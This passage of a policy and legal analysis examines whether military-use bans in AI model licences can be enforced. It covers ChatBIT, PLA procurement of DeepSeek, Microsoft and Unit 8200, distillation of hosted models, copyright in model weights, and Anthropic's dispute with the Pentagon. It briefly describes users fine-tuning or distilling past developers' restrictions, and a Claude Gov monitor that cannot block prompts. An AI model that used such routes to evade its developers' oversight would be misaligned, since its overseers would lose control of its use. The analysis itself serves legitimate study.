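They tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had built on a Llama model of the same size. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on all four measures, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue ought to beat a general chatbot on such a test, and a close match in wording does not make an answer reliable enough for a commander.

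Cheung (2024) gives an example from the paper in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a report for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. When the team asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly.

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters article by Pomfret and Pang, brought the paper to wide attention on 1 November 2024. They reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4. Cheung attributes the 90% figure to Vicuna, the chatbot that ChatBIT beat, so it is not a claim about ChatBIT's own performance.

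The researchers intended ChatBIT for intelligence analysis and planned to explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. They did not say whether it had entered service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much, because 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most models. But the trillions of tokens go into the base model. Meta had already trained the one the team used, and further training usually needs far less data.

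Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta added that it took measures to prevent misuse.

### Which Llama licence did ChatBIT break?

Accounts differ on whether the team used the first LLaMA model or Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues named "LLaMA-13B", which is how Meta wrote the name of the first model. Pomfret and Pang called it "Llama 2 13B" but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Llama 2 came out that July. Other outlets carried the Reuters story with different wording. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) has "an earlier Llama 2 13B", while OODA Loop's article of the same title has "an earlier Llama 13B".

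Cheung made the same mistake as Pomfret and Pang. He wrote that the model was based on Llama 2, but cited the February 2023 paper that introduced the first LLaMA. Acen (2025) repeated the error in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, giving the base model as "Llama-2-13b", but Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, gives "Llama 13B". The base was almost certainly the first LLaMA, since ChatBIT's developers named it and the release date fits no other model.

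The breach is clearer under the first LLaMA licence than under the Llama 2 policy. The first licence allowed non-commercial research but separately forbade "military purposes". Without that ban, a team made up largely of university researchers might have claimed the research permission. Under the less clear wording of the Llama 2 policy, the team could have argued that answering questions from public sources endangered nobody. Meta apparently cited the wrong document when it pointed Reuters to the acceptable use policy, which it did not introduce until Llama 2.

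The press reports do not explain how the team obtained the weights. If the team got them from someone other than Meta, it may never have accepted the licence, and Meta might have to rely on copyright instead of contract.

### Other military and police work on Llama

Other Chinese researchers definitely used Llama 2. According to Cheung, a team at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned maker of military aircraft, had it choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. A second program, which learned by trial and error, adjusted tactics from moment to moment. Together, they raised the reward score, which measured how well the jamming worked in the simulation, by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, used the largest Llama 2 model to explore how simulated troops could make decisions in training exercises.

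Meta's ban on "military, warfare" uses covers both projects. The AVIC team could not easily argue that its work was harmless, because jamming a radar in air combat helps one pilot survive and kill another. The team's simulation injured nobody, but its purpose was to develop tactics for real aircraft.

The police cases are less clear. Chinese police researchers have studied Llama for summarising incidents, classifying events and deciding which calls need a response first, including in the city of Yueqing. Cheung presents this alongside the military work as a failure of Meta's restrictions. However, Meta had dropped its general ban on surveillance with Llama 2. The later policies require a legal right to the data, which a Chinese police force would probably say it had. If the police used the first LLaMA, its ban on surveillance would cover much of the work.

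Haver concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" used models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, as well as Chinese ones, to develop intelligence tools. The licence for BigScience's BLOOM has no weapons clause, so intelligence officers who used that model to sort foreign news reports may not have broken the licence.

### Procurement records and Chinese models

Chinese military buyers have increasingly asked for Chinese models since early 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that asked for DeepSeek-based tools. Private companies won most of the contracts. A Reuters review published by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders that year indicating use of DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

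*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests for DeepSeek in translation and flight-path analysis, a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, and propaganda systems for "psychological attack". The two researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had analysed thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years.

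In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published more procurement records. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), one notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems. Another, from July, was a request for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist doctors.

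Most of these records don't show that anyone broke a licence. DeepSeek dropped its military ban with R1 and the updated V3 in early 2025, so a unit that asked for "DeepSeek" that summer could have meant a model whose licence allowed military use. The many Qwen models under Apache 2.0 also allow it. Chinese police forces were testing DeepSeek in video surveillance, but mostly used it to draft documents and do other basic tasks. Even DeepSeek's older licence allows police use.

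MiniMax is a better test. In a request for comments issued in May 2026, the Chinese military listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models for building software and AI agents on an internal network. MiniMax had restored its ban on military use three months earlier. The military could still have complied by choosing MiniMax's 2025 M1 model, which has no such ban. IANS reported only the names of the model families, so it is unclear which MiniMax model the military had in mind. At the least, the ban did not stop the military from considering MiniMax's models.

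McFaul and Bresnick describe a May 2025 request by a PLA laboratory for sixteen advanced Nvidia chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model for research that included infrared signatures. DeepSeek had published a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 built on Meta's Llama 3.3. If the laboratory meant that model, using it for this research would have broken Meta's military ban, which covers derivatives.

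### What the records can and cannot show

A procurement notice shows that a unit wanted to buy a tool, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked, or that anyone used it in an operation. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the records it reviewed. A contract award is stronger evidence, because a company has at least agreed to supply the tool.

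Research papers such as the one on ChatBIT are better evidence of a breach than patents, because the papers report that the model has already been trained or run, while a patent applicant can describe a system without having built it. Military researchers who train a restricted model for a military purpose have broken its terms even if the result is never used outside the laboratory.

Companies and researchers also have reasons to exaggerate in these documents. Haver cautioned that companies selling AI intelligence tools tend to overstate how well the tools work. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Some PLA analysts were also sceptical of DeepSeek and warned that its V3 model sometimes assigned targets too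 aggressively.

Public records are also a poor guide to the scale of use. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so dozens of requests for DeepSeek in six months are a tiny share, and secret purchases do not appear. These studies covered only China, so they cannot show whether Chinese forces ignore licences more often than other armed forces.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

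Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is a useful comparison because Microsoft ran the services on its own servers and knew who its customer was. However, the dispute concerned cloud storage as well as AI, and Microsoft had no general ban on military customers.

In May 2025, after press reports and complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) reported on a review of its work for Israel's defence ministry. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, or its AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

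Those terms included an acceptable use policy and an AI code of conduct. They required human oversight and access controls, and forbade using the services to inflict harm or affect people in ways the law prohibits. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines. It also could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

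On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and confirmed that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

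On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* quotes him as saying the review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian* report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel.

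Windows Report's *Microsoft Blocks Some Azure and AI Services for Israel's Defense Ministry* explains that the reviewers used the company's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. Microsoft did not read the stored files to reach this conclusion. The records could show how much storage the ministry used and where, but storage figures look much the same whether the files hold intercepted calls or payroll records. The journalists' sources described what was in the files.

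Microsoft presumably had many of the same business records during the first review, when it found no breach. It described the *Guardian*'s allegations as "additional and precise", which suggests that the reviewers learned what to look for from the newspaper and not from Microsoft's own monitoring.

The cut-off came too late to stop the unit from keeping the data. *The Guardian* reported, in extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, though neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment. Microsoft could stop the unit from using the disabled services, but it could not stop the surveillance if another provider would take the data.

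### Copying what a hosted model can do

A military user can also gain a lasting benefit from a hosted model by training its own model on the outputs, a method called distillation. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Chinese military researchers had done this with OpenAI and Anthropic models. Reuters had reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents.

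In its version of the story, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline describes how one PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit did this. The unit wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely on military networks. OpenAI could block the unit's account, but that would not affect the new model.

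Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic said that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and that it monitors for violations of its policies, but this monitoring did not prevent the research. As with ChatBIT, the public learned of the use because the researchers published a paper.

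### Where enforcement broke down

The table divides enforcement into detecting the use, identifying the user, proving a breach and applying a sanction, and compares four cases.

| Case | Detection | User's identity | Proof of breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | The researchers published a paper | Named authors and institutes | Strong: they stated the base model and the military purpose | Meta could not disable their copy |
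| PLA request for MiniMax models | A procurement notice | The Chinese military | Weak: no proof of use, and one version allows it | MiniMax could not disable a downloaded copy |
| PLA unit using GPT-3.5 | The researchers published a paper | A named unit | Depends on OpenAI's terms at the time | OpenAI could block access, but not the unit's own model |
| Unit 8200 | Journalists' sources | An existing Microsoft customer | Partial: storage records supported the reporting | Microsoft disabled services after the data had reportedly moved |

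In all four cases, either the user disclosed the use or someone outside the company revealed it. The researchers who built ChatBIT disclosed so much that Meta had little left to prove, and enforcement failed only at the stage of imposing a sanction. They could have left the name of Meta's model out of their paper, and more careful users may never be detected.

A company that hosts its service can act on incomplete evidence and let the customer object. Smith claimed only that Microsoft had found support for "elements" of the reporting, and the review was still going on when he announced the cut-off. He also stressed that Microsoft, like any company, decides which services to offer. If the customer has downloaded the model, the developer may have to prove its case in court, assuming it can sue a state.

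Better tools could help detect breaches. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking whether users follow licence terms were "severely lacking". A code scanner may detect a restricted model in a product but not whether the product selects targets. McDuff and colleagues suggested fingerprints, which identify the model a derivative came from, and watermarks, which mark a model's output. Both work only if an outsider can examine the model or its output. The PLA's request of May 2026 required the models to work without an internet connection, so no output would reach the developer.

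McDuff and colleagues also expected some developers to deliberately make their models bad at forbidden tasks. This might deter a casual user, but the ChatBIT team found that Llama answered military questions poorly and trained it until it improved.

Even official investigators have trouble tracking where these models are used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated Chinese models in American businesses with the House's committee on China, requesting documents from companies and receiving classified briefings. It still concluded that much of the use was hard to track, because companies can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A developer of an open-weight model has no power to demand documents from the companies that use it.

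### Organisations that stayed away

Breaches appear in papers, leaks and procurement notices, but a company that reads a licence and picks another model usually publishes nothing about it. The documented cases would therefore make military clauses look ineffective even if hundreds of companies had obeyed them. Contractor and colleagues expected corporate lawyers to bring about this kind of unpublicised compliance.

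The best direct evidence comes from Albergotti's anonymous sources, who said Anthropic refused to let federal law enforcement contractors use Claude for surveillance. If that account is right, these lawful organisations asked for permission and, when refused, did not use Claude for that purpose. But Anthropic could have cut them off, so their behaviour shows little about users of downloaded models.

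For Llama, the evidence from November 2024 is mixed. Scale AI announced Defense Llama the same day Meta announced its exception for US defence work, which suggests that the ban had at least kept Scale AI from selling such a product openly. But Lockheed Martin and Scale AI had already begun working with the model. They may have had Meta's private permission, in which case they obeyed the clause by asking first. Letters from contractors asking Meta for permission, or legal advice against using Llama, would help show how many other contractors held back.

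Even if records showed that a contractor had avoided Llama, the military clause might not have been the reason. The first LLaMA licence excluded all commercial work, and a defence company might also reject a model because it performed badly or had not passed a security review.

The PLA's turn to DeepSeek raises the same difficulty. Haver judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1 without the old military ban. The change of licence was probably a minor reason at most, since PLA researchers had openly ignored Meta's ban the year before. R1 was also a much stronger model, and Cheung and Lau found that PLA researchers valued DeepSeek for running on modest Chinese chips and reducing dependence on Western technology.

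Meta's later changes offer a way to separate these causes. If defence companies in the countries Meta added to its exceptions in September 2025 began using Llama soon afterwards, while similar companies in countries without permission did not, the ban had probably kept the first group from using it.

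## Can a licence clause be enforced against a government?

If an American armed service breaks the military ban in a model's licence, the developer can at best win money from the government. A copyright owner cannot get a court to order the service to stop. To claim money, the developer needs a copyright in the weights or a contract with the government, and it may have neither. If a foreign armed force breaks the ban, the developer may not find a court willing to hear the case.

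### Does copyright protect model weights?

Copyright is the obvious basis for a model licence, because anyone who downloads a model copies it and needs the owner's permission. But Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright law probably does not cover model weights.

The US Copyright Office requires a work to have a human author. It refuses to register most material that a machine generates from a prompt, because the person who wrote the prompt did not control how the machine carried it out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to a model's weights. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright law also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights are essentially a procedure for turning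 inputs into outputs.

Developers can reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though people cannot easily read it, and that someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer might still persuade a court that months of selecting data and correcting a model's behaviour amount to authorship, but the court would have to treat training more generously than the Copyright Office treats prompting. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, likewise concludes that weights are neither expressive works nor discrete inventions, so they fit poorly into both copyright and patent law.

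Rights in other parts of the package don't help the developer much. Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but an army can load the same weights into a different program. A developer could argue that its model has memorised text the developer owns, but that would strengthen the case of authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models store their text. Trade secret law doesn't protect the weights once the developer has published them.

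If Henderson and Lemley are right, an OpenRAIL licence loses its main means of enforcement. Like copyleft, it relies on withdrawing permission from anyone who breaks the terms, which has no effect on a user who never needed permission.

### How far can a contract replace copyright?

A contract can cover material that nobody owns, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the licence, and US courts generally enforce such agreements. They are much less willing to enforce terms that merely appear on a website. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. A military laboratory that downloads such a copy may have no contract with anyone, whereas a copyright would bind it even without one.

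It is also unclear who may sue once the restrictions have passed down a chain of derivatives. The BigScience licence requires each distributor to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision", but Mitchell could not tell who was supposed to enforce it. If another company improves a BigScience model and a user of the improved version breaks the terms, BigScience, the other company or both might be able to sue. He also could not tell whether the other company would have to act, or whether the victim could. He suggested that a stronger licence would expressly let people harmed by a forbidden use enforce it. Under the present wording, someone wrongly identified by police using a crime-prediction tool built on BLOOM would have trouble suing over the licence.

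A user who did agree to the terms could argue that federal copyright law overrides them (pre-emption). On this argument, Congress deliberately left some material free to copy, and a company should not be able to recreate a copyright in it by posting terms on a website. The federal appeals court for New York accepted this argument when the lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying from its pages. Several other appeals courts usually uphold such contracts.

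Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive than bans on training rival models, because they govern how people use a model, not just whether they copy it. A military ban presumably belongs in this group. They see a greater threat in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which Judge William Alsup ruled that the social network X could not use its terms of service to create a private copyright system over its users' posts. A court that followed him might object to standard terms governing millions of downloads of uncopyrighted weights. But Alsup distinguished such terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. A contract like OpenAI's with the Pentagon is therefore less vulnerable to this objection than a licence that users accept with a click.

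### Conditions and promises

If a court accepts that copyright covers the weights, the developer's remedy depends on whether the military ban is a condition of the licence or a promise by the user, which lawyers call a covenant. A user who breaks a condition has no permission to copy the weights and so infringes copyright, whereas a user who breaks a covenant keeps that permission and can be sued only for breach of contract. As Proskauer's *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008) explains, a contract claim leads only to damages. Damages for misusing something the owner gave away may be close to nothing, so a developer that wants the use to stop would much rather have a condition.

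The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote free software for programming the chips in model trains. He accused a company with a rival product of copying some of the group's files without crediting the authors or recording its changes, both of which the licence required. The trial court treated these requirements as promises and refused a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continues. The appeals court disagreed because the licence granted its rights "provided that" users met the requirements, and under California law those words usually create a condition. It told the trial court to reconsider the injunction. According to a summary in The Formicary (2008), the appeals court reasoned that damages for breaking a free licence are so speculative that the restrictions might be meaningless without an injunction.

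Not all AI developers make compliance with their use restrictions a condition of the licence grant. BigCode does, but Meta's Llama licences only state that use "must" follow the acceptable use policy, which reads more like a promise. Meta can overcome this by terminating the licence, after which the user has no permission to make further copies.

Even a clearly worded condition may fail if it has too little to do with copying. Jacobsen's requirements governed how people changed and distributed his files, and copyright gives an author control over both. Henderson and Lemley cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), in which the federal appeals court for the western states required a connection between the broken term and the owner's rights under copyright. The court treated a ban on using automated players in an online game as a promise rather than a condition. A ban on targeting looks similar, because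 an air force makes the same copy of a model whether it uses the model to rank targets or to translate documents. The developer could point out that running a model copies it into the computer's memory, but running a game does too, and the court still treated the ban on automated players as a promise.

### Has any court enforced a use restriction?

No court is known to have enforced a use restriction in an AI model licence, against a government or anyone else. As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over one, and no later case is known. Anthropic's litigation with the US government concerns the government's punishment of the company for refusing to drop restrictions, not a breach of a licence.

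Meta came closest to enforcement in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting the first LLaMA model. It was trying to control copying, not to stop a forbidden use, and it gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

Developers have reasons not to bring the first case. Many trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbid scraping, and those websites could use a developer's argument for strict enforcement of its own licence against it. If the developer lost, cautious corporate lawyers would also have less reason to advise compliance with model licences.

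Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses of AI. This makes sense for abuses such as fake sexual images, which most legislatures already want to stop. It is less promising for military use, since a legislature that pays for an air force is unlikely to ban it from using AI for targeting.

### Suing the United States

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. In section 1498(b) of title 28 of the US Code, the United States consents to copyright claims, but only for "reasonable and entire compensation", and only in the Court of Federal Claims. OpenJurist's *28 USC 1498* shows that the section also covers contractors who act for the government with its "authorization or consent". A federal procurement rule, *27.201-1 General*, states that the copyright owner cannot get an injunction and cannot directly sue a contractor whose infringement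 the government has authorised. Jacobsen therefore could not have obtained the injunction he wanted if the navy had copied his software.

The statute works like compulsory purchase. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit described the government as taking what is essentially a "compulsory, non-exclusive license". Bitmanagement had allowed the US Navy to install its 3D graphics program widely, on condition that the navy used tracking software to limit how many people ran the program at once. The tracking did not work, and the program became available on more than 429,000 computers. Because the navy had broken the licence condition, its copying was infringement. Bitmanagement asked for $200 a copy, or $85.9 million, but received $154,400, based on the fee the court thought the two sides would have negotiated for the navy's actual use.

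The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) involved a more serious breach. The Defense Department had licensed data-sharing software for medical records, and its contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies. The software could detect copying, but that feature was a security risk on the government's networks, so the department had to monitor itself. While the two sides were negotiating payment for the extra copies, an official ordered the deletion of other copies that the department had not disclosed. 4DD learned of this only during its lawsuit. The company sought more than $5 billion. The trial court awarded $12.7 million and ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions over the deleted evidence.

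In July 2026 the appeals court upheld the trial court's general method but sent part of the award back. The trial court had wrongly assumed that the negotiators would have foreseen the project's cancellation, and this assumption reduced the price. It had also based $150,000 of the award on the penalty for wilful infringement. Owners can't recover such enhanced damages from the government, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026). 4DD has since asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (Lyskawa, 2026).

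Both companies were selling software, so the courts could look at their prices. A developer that gives its model away and refuses military customers on principle has no price for a court to use. The court would still imagine a negotiation that ended in agreement, and would treat the developer's objection only as a question of how much it would have charged. In *4DD* the trial court also valued copies in a computer's working memory at zero, and running a downloaded model makes copies of this kind. The law does set a minimum award, currently $750.

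The government's consent to be sued has other limits. In *Blueport Company LLC v. United States* (2008), as described by Loeb & Loeb, a firm working for the government altered a program to bypass its built-in expiry date. The owner sued for infringement and for the tampering, but the Court of Federal Claims dismissed both claims because the government had not waived its immunity. A developer whose model included a technical lock against military use might likewise have no claim over the lock's removal. The official text of the statute on GovInfo also excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". That would probably rule out a claim over a model that the US Air Force ran at a base in Germany.

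Section 1498 does not cover state and local police. A software company won a jury award against the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department for copying beyond its licence, a case the Federal Circuit discussed in *Bitmanagement*. State agencies are harder to sue for money, because the Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from copyright claims. A court may still be able to order state officials to stop infringing. The position is roughly the reverse for a federal body such as the air force, because section 1498 lets an owner claim money but not obtain an order to stop.

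### When do licence terms bind a government buyer?

A developer may do better with a contract claim if the government bought the model. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation rule long numbered FAR 12.212, agencies acquire commercial software on the public's customary licence terms, provided those terms are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Under an equivalent rule in the Defense Department's own supplement, DFARS 227.7202, the department gets only the rights in the licence and has to negotiate for any others it needs.

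In principle, an air force that buys a model under a licence banning military use has to obey the ban. But if the air force wants the model for targeting, a competent contracting officer would notice the conflict and either negotiate the ban away or buy something else. The ban therefore protects the developer mainly when the buyer is careless or changes its plans after the purchase.

Federal law makes some common licence terms unenforceable against an agency. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, so an agency generally cannot promise to cover a company's losses without limit. Meta's Llama licences include a promise of this sort. The government could refuse that term and still be bound by the military ban, because the ban does not require it to spend money.

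These rules fit free downloads badly because they are about purchases with public money. Only an official with authority to make contracts can bind the United States. An airman who clicks "I accept" on a download page almost certainly lacks that authority, so the government could deny that it agreed to the ban. The developer could reply that the airman then had no licence and infringed its copyright by downloading the model. The dispute then returns to section 1498 and the doubt about whether copyright protects weights.

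### Foreign armed forces

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts cannot hear a case against a foreign state unless an exception applies. The most useful exception covers commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. Courts judge whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose, so an army's purchase of boots is commercial even though the boots are for war.

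Meta could argue against the Chinese military institutes behind ChatBIT that accepting a Llama licence is a commercial act, since companies accept software licences every day. The institutes would answer that Meta's real complaint was about military intelligence work, which only states do. The Llama licences also give California courts jurisdiction over disputes, and a state that accepted this clause might have waived its immunity. But Meta would have to show that the ChatBIT team accepted the licence and had authority to bind the state.

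US copyright law also generally does not cover copying done entirely abroad. Even winning a copyright claim would not help much, because the Act protects a foreign state's military property from seizure to pay a judgment.

The remaining option is to sue a state in its own courts, which is realistic in some allied countries. In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets copyright owners sue the government for damages. The court cannot issue an injunction against the government, but it can declare the owner's rights. By contrast, few American companies would expect a Chinese court to order the People's Liberation Army to stop using a model.

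### The same model, two defendants

Suppose an American developer publishes an open-weight model under a licence that bans military use. The US Air Force downloads the model and uses it to rank targets at a base in Nevada, and a private contractor downloads it and builds targeting software. The table sets out the developer's claims, assuming that copyright covers the weights and that the ban is a valid condition. The contractor has two rows because its position depends on whether the government has consented to its use of the model.

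| User | Copyright claim | Contract claim | Can a court order the user to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force | Against the United States, for money | Only if an authorised official accepted the licence | No |
| Contractor with the government's consent | Against the United States, for money | Against the contractor, if it accepted the licence | Possibly, under the contract |
| Contractor acting on its own account | Against the contractor, in an ordinary federal court | Against the contractor, if it accepted the licence | Yes, under copyright |

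If copyright does not cover the weights, the developer loses every claim in the second column. It would probably have no claim left against the air force, which could deny having made a contract. It could still sue a contractor that clicked to accept the licence, unless the court held that copyright law pre-empted the claim.

The government's consent matters most for the contractor. In *4DD*, the trial court let the infringement claim against the United States go ahead partly because the government had "authorized or consented to" its contractor's use of the software. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026) reports a similar result in a patent case, in which AeroVironment was immune from a claim over the Mars helicopter it developed for NASA and a copy on Earth. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors Part 2* describes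 a limit on this immunity from another patent case, in which the court distinguished a contractor that needed the invention to meet the government's specifications from one that chose it independently. If the air force's contract named the restricted model, the contractor would probably be safe from a copyright suit. If the contract only asked for targeting software and the contractor picked the model itself, the developer would have a better argument that the government had never consented.

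The government often gives blanket consent through a standard contract clause, but that clause covers only patents. A contractor relying on consent to use a copyrighted model would have to find that consent elsewhere in the contract or in the government's conduct.

The contract claim against the contractor may survive even where the government has consented, because section 1498 covers infringement, not breach of contract. An injunction based on that claim is probably the developer's best chance of stopping work on an air force project. But judges have discretion over injunctions and consider the public interest, and the contractor would argue that stopping the work endangered national security. If the judge refused, the developer could seek damages, but it would have to prove what it lost through the misuse of a model it had released for free.

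A contractor acting on its own account, for example by building a demonstration product that it hopes to sell to several armed forces, is much more exposed. The developer could ask an ordinary federal court for both damages and an injunction. If the air force then bought the product and consented to the contractor's use of the model, the developer would from then on probably have to bring any copyright claim over the air force work against the United States, and could no longer get a copyright injunction to stop that work.

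## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions?

Early in 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two bans on military uses of Claude. Anthropic refused, and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

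### Two bans that Anthropic could not enforce

By January 2026 Anthropic had already relaxed most of its rules for the US military. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted a policy that let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. This appears to go further than the exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024, which still ruled out malicious cyber operations. But the policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means attacks in which a machine decides to kill.

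Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. The military used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. A monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. In these respects Claude Gov resembles a downloaded Llama model more than the ordinary Claude service, where Anthropic can watch and suspend users. Anthropic's main practical power over the Pentagon was to decline to supply the next version.

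The Pentagon had seen no security risk in this arrangement. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions, but not the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

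On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum directing officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the department buys AI services. After that, Michael could accept Anthropic's two bans only by making an exception to a rule for all suppliers. Six days later Amodei told Michael by email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

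Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The press quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

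Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, and the State Department, the Treasury and others soon began cutting ties.

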